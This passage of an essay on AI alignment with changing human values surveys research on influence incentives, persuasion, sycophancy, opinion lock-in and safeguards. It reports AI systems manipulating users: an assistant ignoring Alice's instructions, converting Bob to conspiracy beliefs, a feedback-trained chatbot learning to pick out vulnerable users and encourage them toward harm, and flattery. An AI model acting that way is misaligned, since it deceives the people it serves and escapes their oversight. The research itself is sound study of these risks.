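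History could provide a test over a longer period. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1780 and have it predict what the British would think of slavery in 1840. They would have to avoid steering it toward the answer they already know. The training text would also come almost entirely from people who were free and could write, so it would contain very little evidence of what enslaved people would later say and do.

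## Why repeated asking can reward an AI for changing people

Until a model passes tests like these, designers who want an AI to keep up with people's moral growth have to go back and ask them. But if the AI's success depends on what people say next year, it can succeed either by serving them better or by changing them so that they are easier to serve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her instructions and calms her down, and Alice ends up eating fast food and feeling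 content. She now approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she gave the instructions.

### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number rating how good each step was. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward.

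In the standard version, the way of calculating the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can now change the person as well as the state of the world, s:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so different versions of the same person can give the same action different scores. The designers have to decide which version's score to use.

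In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him one turns him into a believer, and a single step without any turns him back. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | Show him conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob applies his own scores to every step, including the steps he would spend as the other version. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the believer would want to see them even if he stopped believing.

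Suppose the AI's reward at each step is the score given by Bob as he is at that moment. The original Bob judges the first conspiracy theory, and the AI loses 100 points. Bob has become a believer by the time he judges all the later ones.

| Steps | Total for leaving him alone | Total for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
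| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI does best to leave Bob alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead, but to convert him if it plans three or more. In the second case, the AI has an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues define this as a situation where every policy with the highest expected score makes the person's views develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing.

Original Bob might try to protect himself by scoring the first conspiracy theory at −1,000. But the believer could respond by scoring the later ones at 1,000, and neither would have any reason to stop choosing more extreme scores.

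An AI may gain by changing someone even when both versions of the person object. In another of the paper's examples, the original person scores being left alone at 5 and interference at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20, so both would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone gives the AI a total of 15, but interfering twice and then stopping gives it 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gets a higher total by creating the changed person because that person gives higher scores to everything.

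### What this means for asking again

The example of the woman whose AI does her food shopping shows how this could affect moral growth. In one version, the AI always buys from whichever supplier she currently scores higher, and its yearly reward is that score.

At the start, she scores the AI's choice at 0.8. As she comes to care more about the animals, her score falls to a low of 0.625, when she rates the two suppliers equally. It then rises, but at her usual pace of change it doesn't return to 0.8 until year 16. The AI would get the maximum score of 1 every year if she cared only about price or only about animals, so it would benefit from making her callous or fanatical.

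Designers could avoid rewarding an AI for changing people by using only each person's first answers, but an AI that serves someone's initial views may entrench them. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the designers first ask him, the AI keeps showing them to him, and if he later stops believing them, it converts him again.

An AI that serves people's initial preferences may also keep them away from experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player enjoys carrying plates and doesn't care about onions, but comes to like whatever he does. He could easily help the team by dropping an onion in a pot as he walks past. A robot partner that serves his initial preferences does best by blocking his way, because he might start to enjoy adding onions and carry fewer plates. A more powerful AI might likewise arrange for someone else to nurse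 a man's mother, if nursing her would lead him to neglect what he cares about now.

Asking people again what they want is the obvious fix, and it sometimes helps. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. An AI that acts on his first answer pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An appendix to the paper considers an AI that replans at every step based on the person's current view. It still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops encouraging him when he comes to hate it.

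Asking again helps Bob less. If he is his original self when the AI asks, the AI leaves him alone. If he is already a believer, he asks for more conspiracy theories and gets them, so he never goes the one step without them that would return him to his original self. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not be enough, because a person in Bob's position may say again that he wants to stay as he is.

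### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

One paper compares eight possible objectives for an AI that deals with people whose views change. Each differs from the others in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the AI does with Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, judging that step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
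| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Converts him, even if there is only one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he starts as one | It entrenches first answers, and can push people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
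| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not change how their views develop | Leaves him alone | It often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he already is one | Some influence pays off in a single step, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Depends on which version the designers choose | Designers may choose badly, and serving that version can still move the real person away from it |
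| ParetoUD | Every version, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | It often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble methods already in use. Recommendation systems that plan ahead to maximize clicks come close to using real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be seen as final reward, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

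Extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in which a wiser version of the person is the judge. Derek's case shows why choosing the right judge may not be enough. The AI serves the Derek who longs to be a poet, and in doing so removes that longing. Similarly, an AI that served a woman's most compassionate self might decide that making her a ruthless fundraiser was the quickest way to relieve suffering.

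Bob's case seems easy, since hardly anyone thinks the AI should convert him. But Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has worked out, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge her, though some would call that paternalistic.

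An AI that has only the scores can't tell Diana from Bob, so any formula based on them either converts Bob or leaves Diana on the couch. It also can't tell moral growth from indoctrination if both versions of the person give the same scores in each case. Designers therefore need to know how a change happened, as Keswani and colleagues also concluded.

The model assumes that the AI knows exactly how each version of a person would score everything and how its actions would change that person. Real designers would have to estimate both, but better estimates alone wouldn't tell them which version to serve.

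### Why looking less far ahead isn't enough

Since the AI gains by converting Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, designers might limit it to one or two. This would prevent some kinds of influence, because an AI that looks one step ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps, and it has no time to make up for an early loss, such as the 100 points it loses on Bob's first conspiracy theory.

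Carroll and colleagues also study real-time reward in a simple, predictable world where a person has two possible views and, after changing, can't change back. They prove that if the AI can earn more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without the change, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the person.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and an AI with a short planning horizon ignores that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon, though, may let a system discover slower strategies, such as getting people addicted. In one artificial case in the paper, influence is the best strategy when the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not when it plans fewer or more. Designers who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would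 miss the problem.

Repeated retraining can also undo the limits of a short planning horizon. Suppose a system chooses one video at a time, picking the one it expects to lead to the longest viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on the sessions its earlier choices produced. If its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the long term. Real systems are messier, and the researchers say nobody has yet studied how much that weakens the effect. Still, anyone who retrained an AI each year to choose whatever made people most satisfied over the following decade would be taking this risk.

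### The safest objective may forbid almost everything

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It allows a policy π only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would expect it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that version θ would expect to give policy π. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one where it can't raise one version's expected score without lowering another's.

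This does allow some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either one. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran expect the same would often be true in real situations.

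ParetoUD lets the person who hasn't grown yet veto a change, as does the rule that a person's earlier and later selves must both approve of it. If an AI in 1789 had known that a slave trader would give up the trade after reading Equiano's life story, ParetoUD would have stopped the AI from persuading him to read the book, because he would have objected to losing his income.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve. That is encouraging, but a friend can usually influence only a few people, who can influence the friend in return.

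### Whether training really finds these strategies

These examples show what an ideal planner would do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would lead a chatbot to behave similarly. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models.

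In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed it so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit this setup is unrealistic, but it is fairly close to Bob's case because the chatbot earned better ratings by changing what people did and how they felt afterwards.

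In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or violence, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from clues about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A survey of average users would probably miss this.

The researchers tried adding more safety training and using other AI models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped only partly, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The results show that training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but they come from a small, old model and simulated people, so they don't show how often this happens in real products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating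 users.

### Removing the AI's stake in the answers

Designers could use people's answers to decide what the AI should do next, but never to grade what it has already done. The AI would act on this year's answers and get no reward from next year's, so it would have no direct reason to make people easier to please. It would still push Derek into poetry before finding out that he hated it, and it would still serve Bob as a believer.

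Removing the incentive also does not prevent accidental influence, since an AI can change people without gaining anything by it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence incentives broadly, to include side effects of whatever the AI is trying to achieve. Other researchers had hoped that such side effects would be fairly harmless, but results from a simulated recommendation system gave them reason to doubt this.

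The company that owns the AI may also benefit from changing what users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users toward commercially or politically valuable wants and then appears only to be serving those wants. If a company sells what the AI recommends, removing the AI's own reward for changing people won't be enough, because the company can still keep whichever version of the AI sells the most.

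Users may be able to push back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide sensibly whether to start something but impulsively when to stop. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose they play 4 songs in a row when the service offers calm music and 12 when it offers the singer. A service designed to maximize listening time will offer the singer unless they refuse her more than two thirds of the time, because accepting one offer in three still averages 4 songs per offer (12 × 1/3 = 4).

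With each refusal, they give up some enjoyment now and benefit only later. Shirali proves that people who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm toward what they really want, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's goal. Giving people a way to object that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight they need. This would be easy to add to re-elicitation, because people could object at any time between rounds of questions. But the model assumes that what people really want stays fixed throughout a session, whereas Bob wouldn't click the button once he believed the conspiracy theories.

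### Comparing people with how they would have changed anyway

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far an AI may move people from where they would otherwise have been. At each step, designers estimate the gap between the person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as an AI that intervenes very little. The gap must never exceed a maximum δ, and the gaps added up over time must not exceed a budget B:

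gap at time t ≤ δ for every t, and gap₀ + gap₁ + … + gap_T ≤ B

In the shopping example, the woman's weight for animal welfare rises by 0.03 a year without the AI's influence. If the AI's recipes and news stories make it rise by 0.05 a year instead, the gap between the two weights grows by 0.02 a year. With δ set at 0.1, the AI would have to stop widening the gap after year 5, and a small budget might stop it sooner.

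This is more flexible than allowing no influence, and it would catch a slow push that no single answer revealed. Kanwal and Tran also let the baseline vary, so that designers could compare an AI teacher with a human tutor. But like the penalty Byrnes considered, the limit restricts good influence as well as bad. And because it compares averages, an AI equally likely to push her toward either extreme could leave the average unchanged and pass.

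The baseline of no intervention may itself be bad. Kanwal and Tran accept that it is an inadequate comparison when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. In a country sliding toward accepting torture, an AI that reminded citizens of their earlier principles would, under this comparison, count as the influence to limit.

Nobody can observe what one woman would have thought without the AI, but researchers could randomly choose a group of people to go without it and compare the average views of users and non-users. This should work reasonably well while an AI is new. Once nearly everyone uses it, even people in the comparison group will hear its opinions from their friends.

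### Letting someone else ask the questions

A separate body could collect the answers, so that the AI being scored does not control how its success is measured. Kanwal and Tran think designers and institutions should control how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for people's views, which they distinguish from its actions. For example, a national statistics office could write the questions and choose when to ask them, without showing them to the AI beforehand.

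That would largely deal with Armstrong's concern that an AI could rig the questions it learns from. It would do less to stop the AI from changing people in the months between surveys, when it is still talking to them. Bob would sincerely tell even the most scrupulous interviewer that he wanted more conspiracy theories.

The statistics office would therefore need to see what the AI had been showing people, and perhaps to stop it from discussing a subject for a while before the office asks people about it. Some countries ban campaigning just before an election for a similar reason. For Bob, a break of one step would restore his original answer. Real people who have spent a year with a persuasive AI would probably need much longer, and some might never change back.

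## How far AI already shapes the views that would be elicited

How long people would need to stay away from a persuasive AI depends on how much it changes their views and how long the changes last. Researchers have measured both, mostly for conversations of a few minutes. Their results matter even if an AI has no incentive to influence people, since it can shape what people will say next year by telling them what it learned from them this year.

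### People who learn from an AI that learns from them

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. Suppose 100 people are trying to find the safe dose of a drug. At every step, each person makes a rough measurement, asks an AI that has combined everybody's latest estimates, and adjusts their own estimate toward its answer. The AI then learns the adjusted estimates before the next step.

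The people go wrong by treating the AI as an independent source. Suppose Ana's measurement suggests a dose of 12. The AI includes her 12 in its answer, so part of what she hears is her own opinion. She counts it as new evidence and becomes more confident. The AI then passes her increased confidence on to the other 99, who count it again.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on one product:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

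N is the number of participants, including the AI, so N − 1 is the number of people. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product of N − 1, λ₁ and λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right answer, and if it is greater than 1, the chance that they ever do is zero.

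With N = 101, the product is 100 × λ₁ × λ₂, so weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough for lock-in to a false belief. Each time an opinion travels from the people to the AI and back, the loop multiplies its influence by the product. The difference between weights of 0.09 and 0.11 is dramatic after 20 round trips:

weights of 0.09: product = 0.81, and 0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.015

weights of 0.11: product = 1.21, and 1.21²⁰ ≈ 45

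In the first case, old opinions lose influence and new measurements correct them. In the second, the group's earliest errors have 45 times their original influence, and new measurements can't outweigh them. Lock-in isn't certain even with a very large number of users, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when the crowd is bigger.

The theorem is about an unknown fact. To apply it to values, we have to assume that there is a right answer, that people's experiences give them independent evidence about it, and that their errors would cancel out if someone combined the evidence properly. A moral realist might accept all this. For a constructivist there may be no true value to miss, but the loop could still cause value drift by making a whole population confident of something just because slightly more people happened to lean that way at the start. The model also leaves out conversations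 between people, who might correct each other.

Re-elicitation raises λ₁, because its purpose is to make the AI follow what people say. In the model of personal assistants by Tomašev and colleagues, users benefited when the assistant followed them closely, since a slow assistant held them back. The lock-in model gives a different result because its users become so confident that new experience hardly affects them, while users in the assistant model keep learning from experience at a steady rate.

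Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Another copy played an expert who summarized everyone's opinions for the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg began evenly balanced and finished around 0.9. However, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Simulated people also often change their minds too easily.

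Evidence from real conversations is more mixed. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

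Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and suggest that variety may sometimes have risen because people were learning to use the models in more ways. The concepts people mention are also only an indirect sign of their beliefs, since two users who both ask about abortion may disagree completely.

### Persuasion in and out of the laboratory

There is much stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds when someone tells it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to give plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual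 added less than a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

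Persuasion depended on the number of claims, whether or not they were true. People were very bad at noticing false claims, and true and false claims were equally associated with a feeling of having learned a lot. This is a problem for designers who hope to recognize moral growth by asking people why they changed.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that asks people their views once a year would therefore miss most of the effect of a single conversation, unless the conversation happened shortly before.

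People in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), or about 1 percentage point of support. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

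The hidden version rarely had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject raised. Those who did see it raised shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users of the hidden version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

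This is the best evidence so far that a company couldn't easily use a chatbot to shift people's politics in secret. Velez and colleagues note that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could also train a model to be persuasive. The result may be a poor guide to moral influence, because people seldom bring up basic income but often ask chatbots for personal advice. A model's moral outlook could affect much of that advice even if no one gives it secret instructions.

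### Moral advice and flattery

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules or one that reasoned from consequences. People moved toward the outlook of the chatbot they talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 1.0 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.5 and 0.7.

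These effects are large, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have just repeated answers they remembered. Talking to the chatbots also reportedly changed people's opinions of real policies, which would be harder to explain by memory.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, which found that a chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient. The 53 participants rated how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0.

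The chatbot nearly always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings often drift that way without any persuasion. The researchers say further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, based on the finding that people found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. That evidence is rather indirect, and it would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed.

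*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's judgments even when it gave no reason. Someone who changes her mind for a good reason may have learned something, but if she changes it because a chatbot told her to, the next round of elicitation will partly record the chatbot's opinion as hers.

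Flattery, by contrast, keeps people as they are. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 then-current models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models told the writers they were not at fault 51 percent of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

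If the man who laughed at jokes about his colleague's stammer had asked such a chatbot about them, it might have reassured him that they were harmless. He might then have been less ready to listen when the colleague described what meetings were like. Flattery may also make people less inclined to have that conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a three-week trial that assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none.

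Designers who watch for suspicious changes in people's answers would miss this kind of influence, because the man's answers would stay the same.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also take part in deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements on behalf of the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then showed the group the statement with the most predicted support, collected criticisms and revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

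This is a useful way to find out what people can agree on. But agreement isn't the same as moral growth. A group of Liverpool merchants in 1780 might have endorsed a well-drafted statement in favor of the slave trade. Members of the groups also communicated through the machine instead of talking to each other, and a system that looks for the statement with the most support may leave out the kind of challenge that Habermas valued in real discussion.

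Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tsirtsis and colleagues in which AI systems that mediate communication can amplify biases across a social network. A popular AI mediator with a slight bias could push thousands of groups the same way, while a human mediator with the same bias affects only a few.

Mediation can also do good without persuasion. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which automated agents encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and overall cooperation increased. An AI might similarly help by introducing people who would otherwise never meet and then leaving them to talk.

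### Assistants that hold people to their old values

An assistant that remembers its user for years could influence her by treating the values it has recorded as her real ones. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the difficulty of deciding when to update that record. Suppose an assistant models both who its user is and who she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. She has told it that she wants to be a vegetarian. When a generous host offers her meat, the assistant reminds her of her goal, and she replies that she no longer cares about it.

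The assistant may have misunderstood her in the first place, she may have changed her values, or she may just want the meat and be making excuses. If it always believes her latest statement, it will help her abandon any commitment as soon as it becomes difficult, but if it never does, it will nag her about values she no longer holds.

Lang proposes that the assistant reason with its user. It would ask what she used to believe, what changed and why, and it would expect a better explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. It could question her but not overrule her. This is sensible when she is making excuses. But some moral growth begins with an experience that people can't explain well, such as nursing a parent, and someone going through it may argue badly. Since AI can out-argue champion debaters, an assistant that makes its user defend every change could talk her out of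 many good ones.

The effects could spread to institutions. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let laws and customs follow what people currently value. The speed at which society changes is then:

speed = v / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

Here v is the speed at which outside forces such as technology would change society by themselves, and κ is how quickly institutions adjust to people's values. As before, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is the assistant's pull on its user, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If κ equals w, society without assistants changes at half of v. If α also equals λ, society with assistants changes at a third of v. Assistants make people lag, and institutions lag too because they follow people. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

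Flattery makes an assistant's outdated picture of people harder for them to escape, because they don't notice that it no longer fits and keep relying on it.

### Comparing the safeguards

The surest way to break the lock-in loop is to collect answers from people the AI has not influenced. Designers could recruit panels at random, have them deliberate for several months without AI, and update the AI only from what they conclude. In the lock-in model, λ₂ would then be zero for everyone the AI learns from, so their opinions couldn't return to them with extra weight. Persuasion fades over five to ten months, which suggests that the effect of one conversation would mostly wear off while the panels deliberate. Nobody knows whether the effects of years of daily use would also fade.

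People willing to join a panel without AI may be unusual, and they lose AI's help with finding and checking facts. It would be best to compare these panels with others that deliberate with AI, since comparing them with ordinary AI users would mix up the effects of AI and deliberation. But the panels would have to be large. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. They could easily miss a smaller influence that mattered across a whole country.

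In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 participants beforehand that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their opinions changed about 48 percent less than those of participants who weren't warned. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

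A warning may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, a possibility Orchinik and Rand leave for future research. A warning about deliberate persuasion may also do little to protect people from flattery or the influence of a model's ordinary moral outlook. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

Using many AI systems would weaken the loop, but only if the systems are separate. If 100 people were divided among ten systems, each learning only from its own ten users, the product for each group would be 10 × λ₁ × λ₂, and lock-in would require weights above about 0.32 in each direction, instead of 0.1. Systems that train on each other's output reconnect the groups. They may also share the same faults, as the 11 flattering models did. Tomašev and colleagues find that if developers build the same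 values into every system, the values of different communities converge even when the communities have little influence on each other.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. These could expose a company that secretly altered the chatbot's instructions, but a bias that was there from the beginning would not show up as a change.

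Qiu and colleagues want researchers to monitor the variety of people's opinions as well, because in their simulations variety fell before lock-in was complete. A fall in variety can be welcome. Opinion on slavery is far less varied than it was in 1800, and hardly anyone would want to reverse that. A fall is more worrying if it follows an update to a popular model, or if it appears mainly among people who use that model heavily. In either case, designers could stop updating the AI from its users' answers until panels had considered the question without AI.

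## How long real deliberation takes and which decisions can wait

Waiting for panels to deliberate has a cost, because AI keeps changing in the meantime. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the pace with a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for t months, they would grow by a factor of:

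growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

Over a year, that is about tenfold.

### From a week to a generation

Surveys are the fastest way to ask people what they think. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

A citizens' assembly takes months. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one in 2026 on how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the process began with local news coverage, including an August 2025 radio report that some local governments in the state were using AI without clear policies. The county council received the assembly's final report on July 8, 2026, a little over ten months after the radio report.

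A whole society usually takes decades to change its moral views. In Gallup's polls, Americans' approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021, but didn't pass half until the 1990s. Britain passed the act that ended slavery in most of its empire 44 years after Equiano published his life story.

| Process | Time | Growth in time horizons at METR's rate |
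|---|---|---|
| One large survey | 1 week | Less than 5 percent |
| Snohomish assembly, first meeting to final report | About 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Snohomish assembly, news report to final report | About 10 months | 7 times |
| One round of yearly re-elicitation | 1 year | 10 times |
| A generation | 25 years | 83 doublings, far too many to extrapolate |

These figures overstate the problem in one way. A model that can work ten times as long doesn't raise ten times as many moral questions, and some questions, such as how much the suffering of farm animals matters, stay the same whichever model is on the market. Questions about what AI should be allowed to do go out of date much faster.

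Better organization could also save a lot of time. Only about two of the ten months in Snohomish County passed between the first meeting and the final report. A standing assembly with members already in place could avoid most of the remaining delay. A government could also start a new assembly every three months, so that it always had fairly recent conclusions. But better organization would not shorten the time it takes a man to change his views about old people by nursing his mother.

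### What OpenAI asked, and what it did with the answers

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

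OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion because, as OpenAI points out, the model had already learned from human preference data and may have agreed with people partly for that reason.

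Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". It declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because someone might use it to target individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research. About seven weeks later, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would allow erotica.

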